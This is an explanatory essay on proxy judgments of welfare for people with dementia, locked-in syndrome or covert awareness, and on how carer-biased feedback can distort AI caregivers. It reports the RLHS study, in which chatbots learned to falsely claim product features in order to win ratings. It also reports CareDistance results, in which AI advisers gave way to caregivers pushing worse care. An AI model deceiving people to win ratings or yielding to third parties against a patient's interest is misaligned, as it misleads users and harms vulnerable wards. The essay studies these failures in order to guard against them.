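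On another questionnaire, DEMQOL, however, proxies rated people's lives about two points higher than the people themselves did. *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life* reports that carers' DEMQOL ratings were higher for people with more severe dementia, while their ratings on the EQ-5D, a general health questionnaire, were lower. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care and usual activities, which dementia takes away. A developer who trains a system on one of these questionnaires therefore takes a position on what welfare is.

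Engel and colleagues also found that the gap grew with the severity of the dementia. When proxies gave their own opinion, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, although the last figure rests on only four observations. Carers may judge worse as the illness advances, or the person's own answers may become less reliable. These studies cover only people who can still answer, so extending their results to a ward is a guess.

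### What shapes a carer's rating

Strained relatives tend to give lower ratings. In Römhild and colleagues' data, an increase of one standard deviation in a relative's burden was associated with a rating about 1.6 points lower relative to the person's own. Ratings were also lower when the person had more symptoms such as agitation. But everything the researchers measured about home carers and the people they looked after explained only 8% of the variation in the gap between the two ratings, so correcting for strain would leave most of the error.

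Carers may also project their own lives onto the patient. *Quality of life in dementia* (Arons, Krabbe and colleagues, 2013) followed 175 pairs of patients and carers for a year. Carers who rated their own health higher on a scale of 0 to 100 also rated the patient's higher, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43. This could be projection, but most of the carers were spouses or children, and the same circumstances can affect both people in a household. The correlation was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when carers answered the EQ-5D's specific questions instead of giving one overall score.

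Staff ratings have a similar weakness. Robertson and colleagues found that distressed or burnt-out staff rated residents' quality of life lower. Relatives gave lower ratings when they saw more use of restraint, when the resident had lived in the home for longer, and when the family paid more towards the fees. Restraint may have made residents' lives worse, but the family's share of the fees seems unlikely to have affected how a resident with dementia felt.

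Carers seem to judge things better when they can see them. *Carers’ recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia* found that carers and people with mild to moderate dementia largely agreed about the person's eyesight. But relatives can misjudge even visible things. In *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations*, relatives' reports about mobility often contradicted measures of how well the person functioned, and staff did better.

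In *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, Kinchin (2025) suggests training carers while the person can still answer. For a few months, a daughter could guess how her mother would rate each day, then see the actual rating. She would learn which signs she had missed, and a care system could learn how much to rely on her judgment. These lessons would gradually become less accurate as her mother's illness changed, but they would be better than starting with no comparison.

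### The disability paradox

Carers' low ratings fit a wider pattern called the *disability paradox*, in which many disabled people rate their lives more highly than others expect. The name comes from Albrecht and Devlieger, who interviewed 153 disabled people for a 1999 study. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts their finding that 54.3% of those with moderate or serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent.

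People with *locked-in syndrome* are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period they remembered from before the illness. Of the 65 people in the final analysis, 47 rated their lives zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

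That makes 72% happy, but the analysis left out 103 of the 168 people invited, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28% to 89%. People who replied but left out the key ratings had more pain than those in the analysis. Helpers had to relay the answers and may have influenced them. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Still, 47 people in a condition that many outsiders would consider unbearable said their lives were at least tolerable, and only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

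Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a later study that surveyed 39 patients twice, six years apart. Nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, which suggests that the good ratings did not just reflect a passing mood. However, this study too could include only survivors.

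Researchers disagree about what the high ratings mean. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* offers two explanations. Outsiders may focus on what a disabled person has lost and fail to foresee how she will adapt, or patients may change what they count as a good life, so that their ratings rise although they feel no better. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS, argues that patients describing their quality of life report the good things they still have without weighing them against the bad.

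On that account, a good rating can coexist with a lot of suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of them had not told clinical staff. The people around a patient can therefore underrate her life as a whole while missing treatable pain.

The paradox does not show that silent patients are generally content, because locked-in patients can think about their situation and find new goals, which an infant or a person with advanced dementia may be unable to do. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* also cites research in which some people's well-being declined for years after they became disabled. The paradox is mainly a reason to distrust confident judgments that a patient's life is not worth living, including those from an AI trained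 on healthy people's opinions.

### Awareness that nobody can see

Some patients who seem unconscious can understand speech. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. The researchers asked them to do things such as imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which records electrical signals from the scalp. Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of these tests.

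A negative result is much less informative than a positive one. Among 112 patients who visibly followed commands or could speak, only 38% passed the brain tests. The tasks require several minutes of concentration, and the analysts set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

These numbers can give very different estimates of how many unresponsive patients are aware. Suppose the tests catch 38% of people who can follow commands, whether or not they can move. With no false positives, about 65% of the unresponsive patients would be able to follow commands. If the tests wrongly flagged 20% of those who could not, the figure would be about 27%.

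Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, measured how often EEG analyses wrongly find that a patient is following commands. They ran ten published analyses on recordings of patients to whom nobody had given a command, so every positive result was false. Three of the analyses gave positive results for 14% to 23% of patients, and the other seven for 0% to 7%. Repeated attempts raised the rate, and with seven tries one analysis flagged 63% of patients at least once. The team had to rebuild most of the analyses from published descriptions, so the originals may perform differently. Bodien and colleagues also used MRI and their own thresholds, so these rates do not show how many of their 60 patients were false positives.

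The problem can be at least partly fixed. A correction to one analysis cut its false positives in new patients from 22.9% to 0.8%. The corrected version still gave a positive result in 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

AI can also look for movements too small for a doctor to notice. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (Cheng, Swarna and colleagues, 2025) describes SeeMe, which tracks individual pores on a patient's face while a recorded voice gives commands such as "open your eyes". Among 36 comatose patients with usable recordings, SeeMe detected eye-opening in 30 and clinicians detected it in 25. On average, SeeMe detected it 4.1 days earlier than clinicians did.

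A sudden voice might make a patient's face twitch even if she understood nothing. The team therefore trained a second program to work out from the movement which command the patient had heard, and it matched eye-opening to its command 81% of the time. Playing nonsense sentences at the same volume would be a useful further check. SeeMe could not use about half of the videos, so it too will miss people.

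### Facilitated communication

The hope of reaching someone who cannot speak has also badly misled carers. In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports the person's hand, arm or shoulder so that they can point at letters or type. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, it began in Australia, where Rosemary Crossley used it in the 1970s and 1980s with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. It seemed to reveal unexpected intelligence in people with severe disabilities. One girl's typed messages persuaded a court to let her leave her institution and go to school. In the United States, messages typed this way included accusations of sexual abuse.

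The accusations made it urgent to find out who was writing. In the early 1990s, researchers began to test this by showing the disabled person and the helper different pictures, without letting either see the other's, and asking the disabled person to type what was in the picture. If the disabled person saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the typed word tended to be "cup". When the helper saw no picture, the answers were usually wrong. The helpers were generally sincere, and had been guiding the other person's hand without realising it.

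The method still has defenders. *Perspective*, a sympathetic article, stresses that helpers were always supposed to withdraw their support as the person's typing improved. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users' messages have a style of their own. But a helper who believes she is taking down someone else's words may well write in a voice different from her own. Typing without help, or passing the picture test, would be much better evidence of authorship.

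### The same test for language models

A language model can now take the helper's place. Suppose a woman who can move only her eyes selects the letters "t" and "h", and her communication aid offers four sentences: "I'm thirsty", "Thank you for coming", "That hurts" and "The music is too loud". Her choice conveys at most 2 bits of information, and the model supplies nearly all the words. This helps her greatly if she can read the sentences and reject them all when none is right. But if her gaze is only drifting across the screen, the aid will produce equally fluent sentences, and her family may not be able to tell the difference. A model trained on her old emails would be even more convincing.

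The picture test works here too. A therapist shows her one of four pictures, hidden from her family and from any camera or microphone connected to the aid, and asks her to say what it was. Over 20 rounds, guessing would get about five right on average, and nine or more only about 4% of the time. The therapist can also feed the aid eye movements recorded on another day, much as Gorenshtein and colleagues ran their analyses on recordings without commands. If the aid still produces sensible messages, the fact that a message makes sense is not evidence that she wrote it.

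Passing the test would show that she can name a picture, but the model might still add things she did not mean when she talks about her feelings. Nobody else knows what she feels, but staff can check whether her answers are consistent by asking whether she wants the music on and, an hour later, whether she wants it off. The aid should also show the words she selected in a different colour from those the model added. If she fails, she may be tired or unable to see the pictures, so staff should test her again in another way.

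### Restoring a channel before asking a proxy

Proxies are often wrong, so carers should try to help a person answer before anyone answers for her. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026) cites a French survey of 44 locked-in patients in which diagnosis took 78 days on average and sometimes more than four years. Kinchin complains that researchers often turn to proxies as soon as someone is diagnosed with dementia, although many people with dementia can still rate their own lives. Römhild and colleagues collected self-ratings from people who scored as low as three out of 30 on a test of mental function.

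The simplest steps are glasses, a hearing aid, an interpreter, and a conversation at the time of day when the person is most alert. Staff can then offer a choice between custard and soup several times, swapping sides at random. A resident with no preference would reach for the custard eight times out of eight in only about one in 256 sets of eight offers. If she always reaches to the left, she will get custard about half the time, and staff will know that they can't infer a food preference from her reaching. Someone who controls her gaze can give more complicated answers with an eye tracker.

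For people who cannot control even their eyes, a *brain–computer interface* may be the only option. In du Bois and colleagues' study, 42 patients wore an EEG headset and tried to control a computer by imagining two different movements. Those who did well enough then used the movements to answer yes or no. Many of the questions had known answers. For example, a recording of a familiar voice asked patients to confirm their name, once with the right name and once with a wrong one. This is a kind of authorship test, because a system that produces answers without the patient's input will get about half of them wrong.

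About 74% of the patients produced signals that the software could decode better than chance, and most of those patients went on to the questions. Many exceeded 70% accuracy at times. At 70% accuracy, the majority answer to a question asked nine times would be right about 90% of the time, if the errors were independent. But the rule for moving patients on from the first stage was one of the three that Gorenshtein and colleagues found too lenient. Their version of the rule passed 22% of patients who had received no commands, and 2.3% when they added a check against chance. Families should therefore see how well a patient does on questions with known answers before relying on her other answers. Even a reliable yes or no does not prove that she has the capacity to make a medical decision.

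None of this works for an infant, who has no answer to give about how her life is going, even if an eye tracker can show what she likes to look at. Nor does it work for people whose dementia is too advanced for them to understand a question or a choice. Some aware patients will also fail every available test. In Bodien and colleagues' study, most of the visibly responsive patients failed the brain tests. In an emergency, there may be no time to try any of these methods.

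For these people, a care system has to use proxies. It should ask several proxies separately, including someone who knows the ward's signals and someone who is not exhausted, and ask about particular events instead of her life in general. It should also keep a record of their disagreements. If a daughter rates an afternoon four out of four and a nurse rates it one, one of them has probably noticed something the other missed. The system should ask someone to go and look, because an average of 2.5 would hide the disagreement.

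## Whose interests proxy feedback carries

A daughter and a nurse may rate the same afternoon differently because one of them missed something, or because they wanted different things from it. If the resident slept from lunch until supper, the nurse had time to catch up on other work, while the daughter had driven an hour for a visit the resident slept through. This can affect their ratings even if both are honest.

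### A rating with two interests in it

Suppose a carer's rating mixes the ward's interests with her own:

rating = w × ward's welfare + (1 − w) × carer's convenience

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the proxy gives the ward's interests, knowingly or not. Suppose a resident shouts every evening, and an AI caregiver can either help staff look for the cause or recommend a sedative.

| Action | Ward's welfare | Carer's convenience | Rating |
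|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | +6 | −2 | 8w − 2 |
| Sedate her | −3 | +6 | 6 − 9w |

The two ratings are equal when 8w − 2 = 6 − 9w, so w = 8/17, or about 0.47. A system trained on the ratings chooses sedation whenever w is lower than that.

A carer with a w of 0.45 gives the resident nearly as much weight as herself. She would rate sedation at 1.95 and finding the cause at 1.6. Under the formula that RLHF commonly uses for human choices, she would prefer sedation about 59% of the time. But a system trained to get the highest rating would recommend sedation every evening, and each time the resident would be nine points worse off than if someone had looked for the cause.

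Carers' convenience deserves some weight. An aide has a fair complaint if a resident kicks her, and an exhausted wife may be unable to keep caring for her husband without a quiet afternoon. But when a single score combines the carer's interests with those of the person receiving care, nobody decides how much the carer's should count or can tell afterwards how much they did.

### A rater who sees only quietness

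Even a w of 1 does not help if the rater cannot see how the ward is doing. Imagine a supervisor who cares only about the resident but knows about her evenings only from a noise log. Sedation quiets the resident within 20 minutes, while finding her infected tooth takes two more noisy evenings. The supervisor would rate sedation higher because, judging by the log, it seems better for the resident.

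Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how training can make this kind of mistake worse. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, who rated the advice before knowing whether the product met their needs. As training went on, the ratings rose while the shoppers' real results got worse, until the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot learned to claim falsely that products had a feature the shopper wanted. When the simulated shoppers saw the likely outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, ratings and results improved together. This method also did better in a study with human participants.

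A care system could similarly ask for ratings a week later, when the rater knows what the dentist found and whether the resident has been eating. A delayed rating can reflect facts that come out eventually, such as an infection or a fall, but not an hour of fear that left no trace, because the resident, unlike a shopper, cannot report it afterwards.

Professional raters can also favour what is easy to see. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between language models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored the answers on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness accounted for 51.6% of the preference that the analysis could explain in the 5,168 comparisons with enough detail, and accuracy and harmlessness accounted for 48.3%. In 19.8% of these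 comparisons, the chosen answer had no safety advantage.

The split is rougher than it looks, because the two groups of features overlap and a complete answer may really be better for the patient. The clinicians also seldom chose an answer they had scored as more harmful (4.0%). Still, a nurse comparing recordings of two baths could easily prefer the one that looks smoother.

### Advisers that give way to a caregiver

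A carer's convenience can also affect a ward through a chatbot's advice, without anyone training a new system. Mishra and colleagues built CareDistance to test for this third-party sycophancy. A language model wrote its 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference material, with 150 each about older people, children and animals. Each case includes an action the source supports and a worse one. The AI adviser plays a doctor or vet, and a second AI plays the relative or owner.

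The patient's condition stays the same across 13 versions of each conversation. In the neutral version, the caregiver asks what to do. In another she wants the worse action, and in a third the better one. The other ten versions give the caregiver one of five personas, such as being frightened or having practical limits, each with and without a request for the worse action. Conversations last up to five turns, and a judge model, GPT-6 Luna, looks for the first response that would give the patient inappropriate care.

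Most models began well. The last three columns below show how often a model's advice became inappropriate within five turns, counting only the cases it answered appropriately when first asked neutrally.

| Model | Appropriate first answer | Later failure, neutral caregiver | Later failure, caregiver wants the worse action | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% | 30.0 |
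| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% | 34.1 |

Kimi K2.5's small increase is not very reassuring, because its advice deteriorated in more than a quarter of the neutral conversations. A seventh model, Muse Spark 1.3, was tested only on the cases about older people and children. Its increases, 6.2 and 11.3 points, were smaller than the other models' in most comparisons.

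When users persisted, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 7.1% at the first reply to 42.0% after one follow-up. In one conversation, a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy four-month-old who spat up and fussed after feeds. The model advised against it, and the parent mentioned no new symptoms but repeated that medicine was the only manageable option. The model then offered to prescribe it, while still explaining that it raised the risk of infection and was not the best first step.

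Of the five personas, the one that stressed practical limits led to the most failures in every model when the caregiver also wanted the worse action. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 33.9% to 65.2%. Several models also did worst on support, rehabilitation and safety, the decisions an AI caregiver would probably face most often. The judge model rated between 78% and 91% of the failures as capable of causing moderate or severe harm.

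Mishra and colleagues also took 112 of the eldercare cases and had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse action. Averaged over the six models in the table, the failure rate rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and by 33.4 when the child did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even if the models treat patients acceptably, it is a problem that they give way about as much to the child. An adviser has some reason to give way to an adult patient with capacity, because she has a right to choose a worse treatment for herself, but her child has no right to choose it for her.

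The models seldom tried to find out what the patient wanted. When the caregiver wanted the worse action, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in 12.6% of the responses that went wrong and 17.5% of the final responses in conversations that stayed appropriate. With a neutral caregiver, the overall rate was 2.4%.

In the paediatric cases, the researchers instructed three models acting as the adviser to put the patient first, explain why a request was inappropriate, and offer alternatives. This helped somewhat, but failures remained common. When a caregiver with a persona wanted the worse action, the failure rate fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 80.8% to 77.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

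Two medical trainees checked 60 of the conversations. One agreed with the judge model about whether and when the advice first went wrong in 80.0% of them, and the other in 73.3%, about as often as the trainees agreed with each other (78.3%). But the trainees found a smaller effect of the caregiver's preference. In 30 matched pairs, the judge found no failures with a neutral caregiver and 14 when the caregiver wanted the worse action, a gap of 46.7 percentage points. The trainees each found eight failures with the neutral caregiver, and 14 and 13 with the other, so their gaps were 20.0 and 16.7 points. The judge's gap was larger partly because the researchers sampled only neutral conversations that the judge had already passed. With so few pairs, the trainees' results are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 40 points.

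The caregivers were also simulated, and they were instructed to keep asking. Real parents might accept the first answer, so these results can't be used to estimate how many patients such advice harms. Because the standard of care comes from clinical guidelines, the judge may have counted some advice as a failure even though a particular patient would have welcomed it.

### Sedation for the staff's benefit

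Nursing homes have faced the choice in the worked example for decades without any AI. In December 2024, a dementia unit in Michigan asked the sons of Marjorie Tingley, who was 85, for permission to sedate her. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) reports that the unit's logs recorded her hitting, kicking or elbowing aides on at least 10 days in the previous month, as they tried to change, dress or bathe her or help her in the bathroom. Her sons resisted the request. Antipsychotic drugs, which doctors often use for sedation, increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. The family is now suing the home, alleging emotional abuse and wrongful eviction, and the home calls the drugs she received routine medication.

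The aides had a real interest in not being hit. But a system trained to reduce incidents in the home's logs might learn to sedate her, even though the incidents happened while someone was handling her. Asking her sons might not correct this. Rau describes families who have to consent to the drugs or risk eviction, and a guardian who consents under that threat is passing on the home's preference.

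*Chemical restraint* means giving someone a sedating drug for the convenience of staff rather than to treat a medical symptom. US rules forbid it in nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reviews 40 inspections and describes homes that did it anyway. One home in Virginia gave an antipsychotic to a woman who made noise at night when staff were slow to answer her call light. In another home, a man grew more agitated and his doctor raised his dose before anyone discovered he had pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, even singing, but nobody reconsidered the dose.

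Another resident hated the shower spray but stayed much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup. This method would have suited everyone, but someone had to record it. Her care plan did not mention it, and she received antipsychotics. A psychiatrist at one home told an inspector that the drugs were more for the staff's benefit.

The inspections are poor evidence of how often this happens now. HHS OIG did not choose a representative sample, and LeadingAge, an association of care providers, notes that the inspections date from 2018 to 2021. Rau cites a broader estimate that one in four Medicare beneficiaries with dementia receives potentially inappropriate prescriptions for antipsychotics or other drugs that act on the brain. Some prescriptions are justified. The American Psychiatric Association accepts antipsychotics for people with dementia when their symptoms are severe, dangerous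 or very distressing to them, and staff have tried other approaches first.

### Who pays and who profits

Sedating residents can also save a home money on staff. Advisory Board (2021), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that homes with worse understaffing use more antipsychotics. Understaffing may also cause distress, as it did for the woman with the call light, so the correlation does not prove that owners use drugs to avoid hiring people.

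Nursing home owners and residents both have a lot at stake. The Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a partisan report by Democrats, cites a projection that a 2024 federal staffing rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. The government has since scrapped the rule. The report also cites a federal audit that found $31 million in Medicare overpayments to a single home.

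An insurer that receives a fixed sum for each member keeps what it does not spend on care, so it may prefer a cheap sedative to a dentist's visit. If it must also pay when a sedated resident falls and breaks a hip, its interests are closer to the resident's. A home that charges by the day and does not pay the hospital bill has less financial reason to prevent the fall.

Companies usually sell AI caregivers to care homes, not to residents. If inspectors judge a home by its records, the manager may well renew the contract for a product that reports 10 episodes of distress a month rather than one that reports 40, even if the first product simply misses more of them. Vendors also control much of the evidence about their products. For example, researchers who want the assessments that homes have recorded with the PainChek app need its maker's approval.

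Guardians can have money at stake too. For example, a son may manage his mother's savings and expect to inherit them. An aide who sits with her for two hours a day at $30 an hour costs $21,900 a year. If he rates her afternoons with only a robot as highly as her afternoons with the aide, perhaps sincerely, the system will learn that she does not need the aide. A guardian who is stealing from the ward has another reason to keep people away, and might ask the system to stop sharing its records. Guardians should not have the authority to stop that sharing.

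### When relieving pain also helps the staff

The interests of wards and carers often coincide. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, checked 2.1 million PainChek assessments for 11 signs, such as screaming, disturbed sleep and resisting care, that earlier research had linked to strain on carers. Residents in severe pain had 5.3 of these signs on average, compared with 0.6 for those in no pain. If pain is causing such behaviour, relieving the pain should also make the staff's work easier.

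These numbers exaggerate the link, because the same 11 signs count towards the app's pain score. A resident who screams and resists care scores higher for pain whether or not anything hurts. Hoti and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had no data on how burdened the staff felt. One of the four authors works for PainChek's maker, which would benefit if homes saw pain assessment as a way to lighten staff's work. Other studies the paper cites support the link better, because they found that treating pain reduced distress and sleep problems.

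The result of the worked example changes when the carer shares the benefit. Suppose that a week after someone finds the infected tooth, the resident has stopped shouting, and the carer now puts her own convenience at +3 instead of −2. Finding the cause then gets a rating of 6w + 3(1 − w), which exceeds the rating for sedation when w is above 0.25. The carer with a w of 0.45, whose rating on the first evening would have taught the system to sedate, now teaches it to look for the cause. But some needs never become convenient to meet, such as that of a dying woman who wants someone to hold her hand through each night.

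### More raters and an advocate

Using several raters can cancel out one person's mistakes but not an interest they all share. If every aide has a w of 0.4, their average rating also has a w of 0.4, and the system still sedates. Adding one advocate with a w of 1 lifts the average above the threshold if there are seven or fewer aides. With eight, the average falls to 0.467 and the system sedates again. Elhassan and colleagues similarly argue that collecting more votes from clinicians increases confidence in a ranking without making it a ranking of safety.

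They recommend reporting safety separately from preference, and care systems could do something similar. Staff could answer two questions, "How was the evening for her?" and "How was it for you?", and the system would learn about the ward's welfare only from the first. The home would then have to decide openly how much the second should count. A tired aide may still let one answer influence the other, so the advocate should be able to veto serious steps such as sedation, rather than just have their feedback averaged with everyone else's.

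The advocate also has to be independent. Each US nursing home must already have a medical director, and a pharmacist must review every resident's medicines at least once a month. Both are supposed to protect residents from unnecessary drugs, but HHS OIG found that they had failed to stop the misuse it describes. An advocate whom the home hires and can dismiss might do no better. A court or public fund could pay her instead, but she would still need time to get to know the ward, because even a stranger with no conflict of interest could mistake the Ethiopian girl's protruding tongue for a refusal.

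*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats the alignment of a system that affects several people as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. The paper describes rules under which nobody gains by misreporting what they want, such as letting a randomly chosen participant decide. But these rules require each participant to report their own preferences. If a resident, her son and an aide each had a one-in-three chance of deciding, and the aide filled in the resident's answers, the aide would have a two-in-three chance.

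Another of their proposals, to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any one person, suits a ward better. In the worked example, a rule that no action may take the resident's welfare below zero would exclude sedation whatever the value of w. Someone still has to estimate her welfare, but it need not be the person who wants her to be quiet.

### Measures and audits the home does not control

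Outcome measures can expose a biased rating if the home cannot adjust them too. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates US nursing homes, has been learning this with antipsychotics. It publishes the share of long-stay residents who receive these drugs and uses it in each home's star rating. CMS reports that the national share fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025.

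But the measure left out residents with schizophrenia, and it relied on the homes to report who had it. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* describes homes that made unjustified diagnoses, which hid their misuse of the drugs and raised their star ratings. Justice in Aging, an advocacy group, cites earlier inspector general figures showing that after drug use began to affect the ratings in 2015, the number of residents listed as having schizophrenia rose by 35%, and the number listed without a supporting diagnosis by 194%.

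CMS responded by adding insurance claims, which also allow it to check the diagnoses. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) puts the national rate at 14.64% on the old measure and 16.98% on the new one, which CMS scheduled for January 2026. In early 2026 the new measure wrongly included some hospice patients, about 2% of the residents it covered, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, a notice from a providers' association. The new measure also counts only antipsychotics, so a home could improve its figure by switching residents to another kind of sedative.

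Neither the vendor's software nor the home's staff should produce all the records used to judge an AI caregiver. Pharmacy claims, hospital admissions and unannounced visits provide outside evidence. They would reveal heavy sedation or frequent falls, but not a rough bath or a lonely afternoon.

Audits allow a closer look, but they help only if someone acts on the results. LeadingAge points out that CMS already audits schizophrenia diagnoses. Yet CMS rejected HHS OIG's recommendations to ensure that medical directors and pharmacists fulfill their responsibilities, and HHS OIG lists all four recommendations from its review of antipsychotic use as open. The Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) argues that the efforts of CMS and the industry have let nursing homes avoid accountability.

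Software is easier to audit than a nursing home in one respect, because an auditor can run the same case again with one detail changed. She could give the system a resident's records with the evening shift fully staffed, then with two aides missing. If it recommends a sedative more often when the aides are missing, the staff's convenience is affecting its advice. CareDistance similarly keeps the patient's condition fixed while changing the caregiver's request. The auditor could also check whether raters score easy shifts higher than hard ones on which the resident fared equally well, but she would need an independent view of how the resident fared.

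Auditors also need to work quickly. HHS OIG published its review about five years after the last inspection, when many of the residents had probably died. An auditor who could see an AI caregiver's records as it made them might question a sedative the same week it was given.

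## What care robots have done for people with dementia

Researchers have tested PARO more than any other robot in dementia care. It is a furry machine modelled on a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. When someone strokes it or talks to it, it moves its flippers, opens its eyes and makes seal noises. A resident with advanced dementia cannot report whether PARO helps her, so every result depends on who observed her and whether that person knew she had the robot.

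### The seal with its robotics switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest PARO trial up to that time, with 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomised whole homes because residents of the same home might have shared a seal. In nine homes, each resident had PARO for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, residents had the same seal with its robotics disabled, and the other nine gave usual care. An assistant handed over the seal with a fixed script, left the resident alone with it and came back to collect it.

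The switched-off seal is a more informative control than usual care. A resident who gets PARO also gets a visitor, a break in a dull afternoon and something soft to hold, any of which might cheer her up. Comparing PARO with usual care measures all of these together, while comparing it with the switched-off seal isolates the effect of the movement and sound, which are what a home pays extra for. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) gives PARO's price as about 8,000 Australian dollars, compared with 250 to 300 for simpler robotic cats and dogs.

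In video recordings, agitation fell by 3.33 units more with PARO than under usual care, on a scale based on how long residents showed it. With the switched-off seal, it fell by 2.05 units more than under usual care, although chance could explain that difference. About three-fifths of PARO's apparent benefit therefore also appeared with what was effectively a stuffed toy. The 1.28-unit difference between PARO and the switched-off seal was not statistically significant either. PARO was clearly better than the switched-off seal only at holding residents' attention. They looked at it 0.61 standard deviations more and talked to it 0.29 standard deviations more.

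| Outcome | Who measured it | Could they tell which group a resident was in? | Result for PARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Research assistants, from video | Yes, the seal was in view | More looking and talking than with the switched-off seal |
| Mood | Research assistants, from video | Yes | Slightly more pleasure than usual care, no clear difference from the switched-off seal |
| Agitation during sessions | Research assistants, from video | Yes | Slightly less than usual care, no clear difference from the switched-off seal |
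| Agitation over two weeks | Care staff | Yes, once sessions began | No significant difference among the three groups |
| Movement and sleep | Armband sensors | Does not apply | Fewer steps, no change in sleep |

Moyle and colleagues describe the assessors as masked, but this meant only that each assessor worked with one group and did not see the others. Assessors could still tell when a seal was switched on, because they could see its tail move. Because each group had different assessors, a difference in how strictly they coded could also look like an effect of the seal. The assessors agreed very closely with one another (a kappa of 0.95), which makes this less likely.

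The staff's ratings covered two weeks instead of 15 minutes, so they are a better guide to a resident's life, but many staff did not fill in the forms, and Moyle and colleagues report changes at week 10 for only 209 of the 415 residents. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest advantage for the moving seal. With about 138 residents in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was roughly a third of a standard deviation or more.

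Some of the benefit came from novelty. In the first week, residents showed 0.59 standard deviations more pleasure with PARO than with the switched-off seal. By week 5 that difference was no longer significant, and five weeks after the sessions ended no benefit remained.

The armbands avoid the problem of observers' expectations. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2018) found in *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* that after ten weeks, daytime steps had fallen more in the PARO group than under usual care, and night-time steps had fallen more than with the switched-off seal. Walking less could be good for a woman who had been pacing in distress but bad for one who needed the exercise. Sleep did not change. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment*, a 2025 review, covers four nursing-home trials of PARO,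 only one of which found better sleep at night.

### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

Two recent meta-analyses found almost the same average reduction in agitation with robots, but one estimate is less precise. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a reduction of 0.36 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.56. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) found a reduction of 0.32, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.71, which includes no effect. The reviews used partly different trials, and Kim and Jeon chose a method that gives wider intervals when there are few trials to combine, which is sensible with only four.

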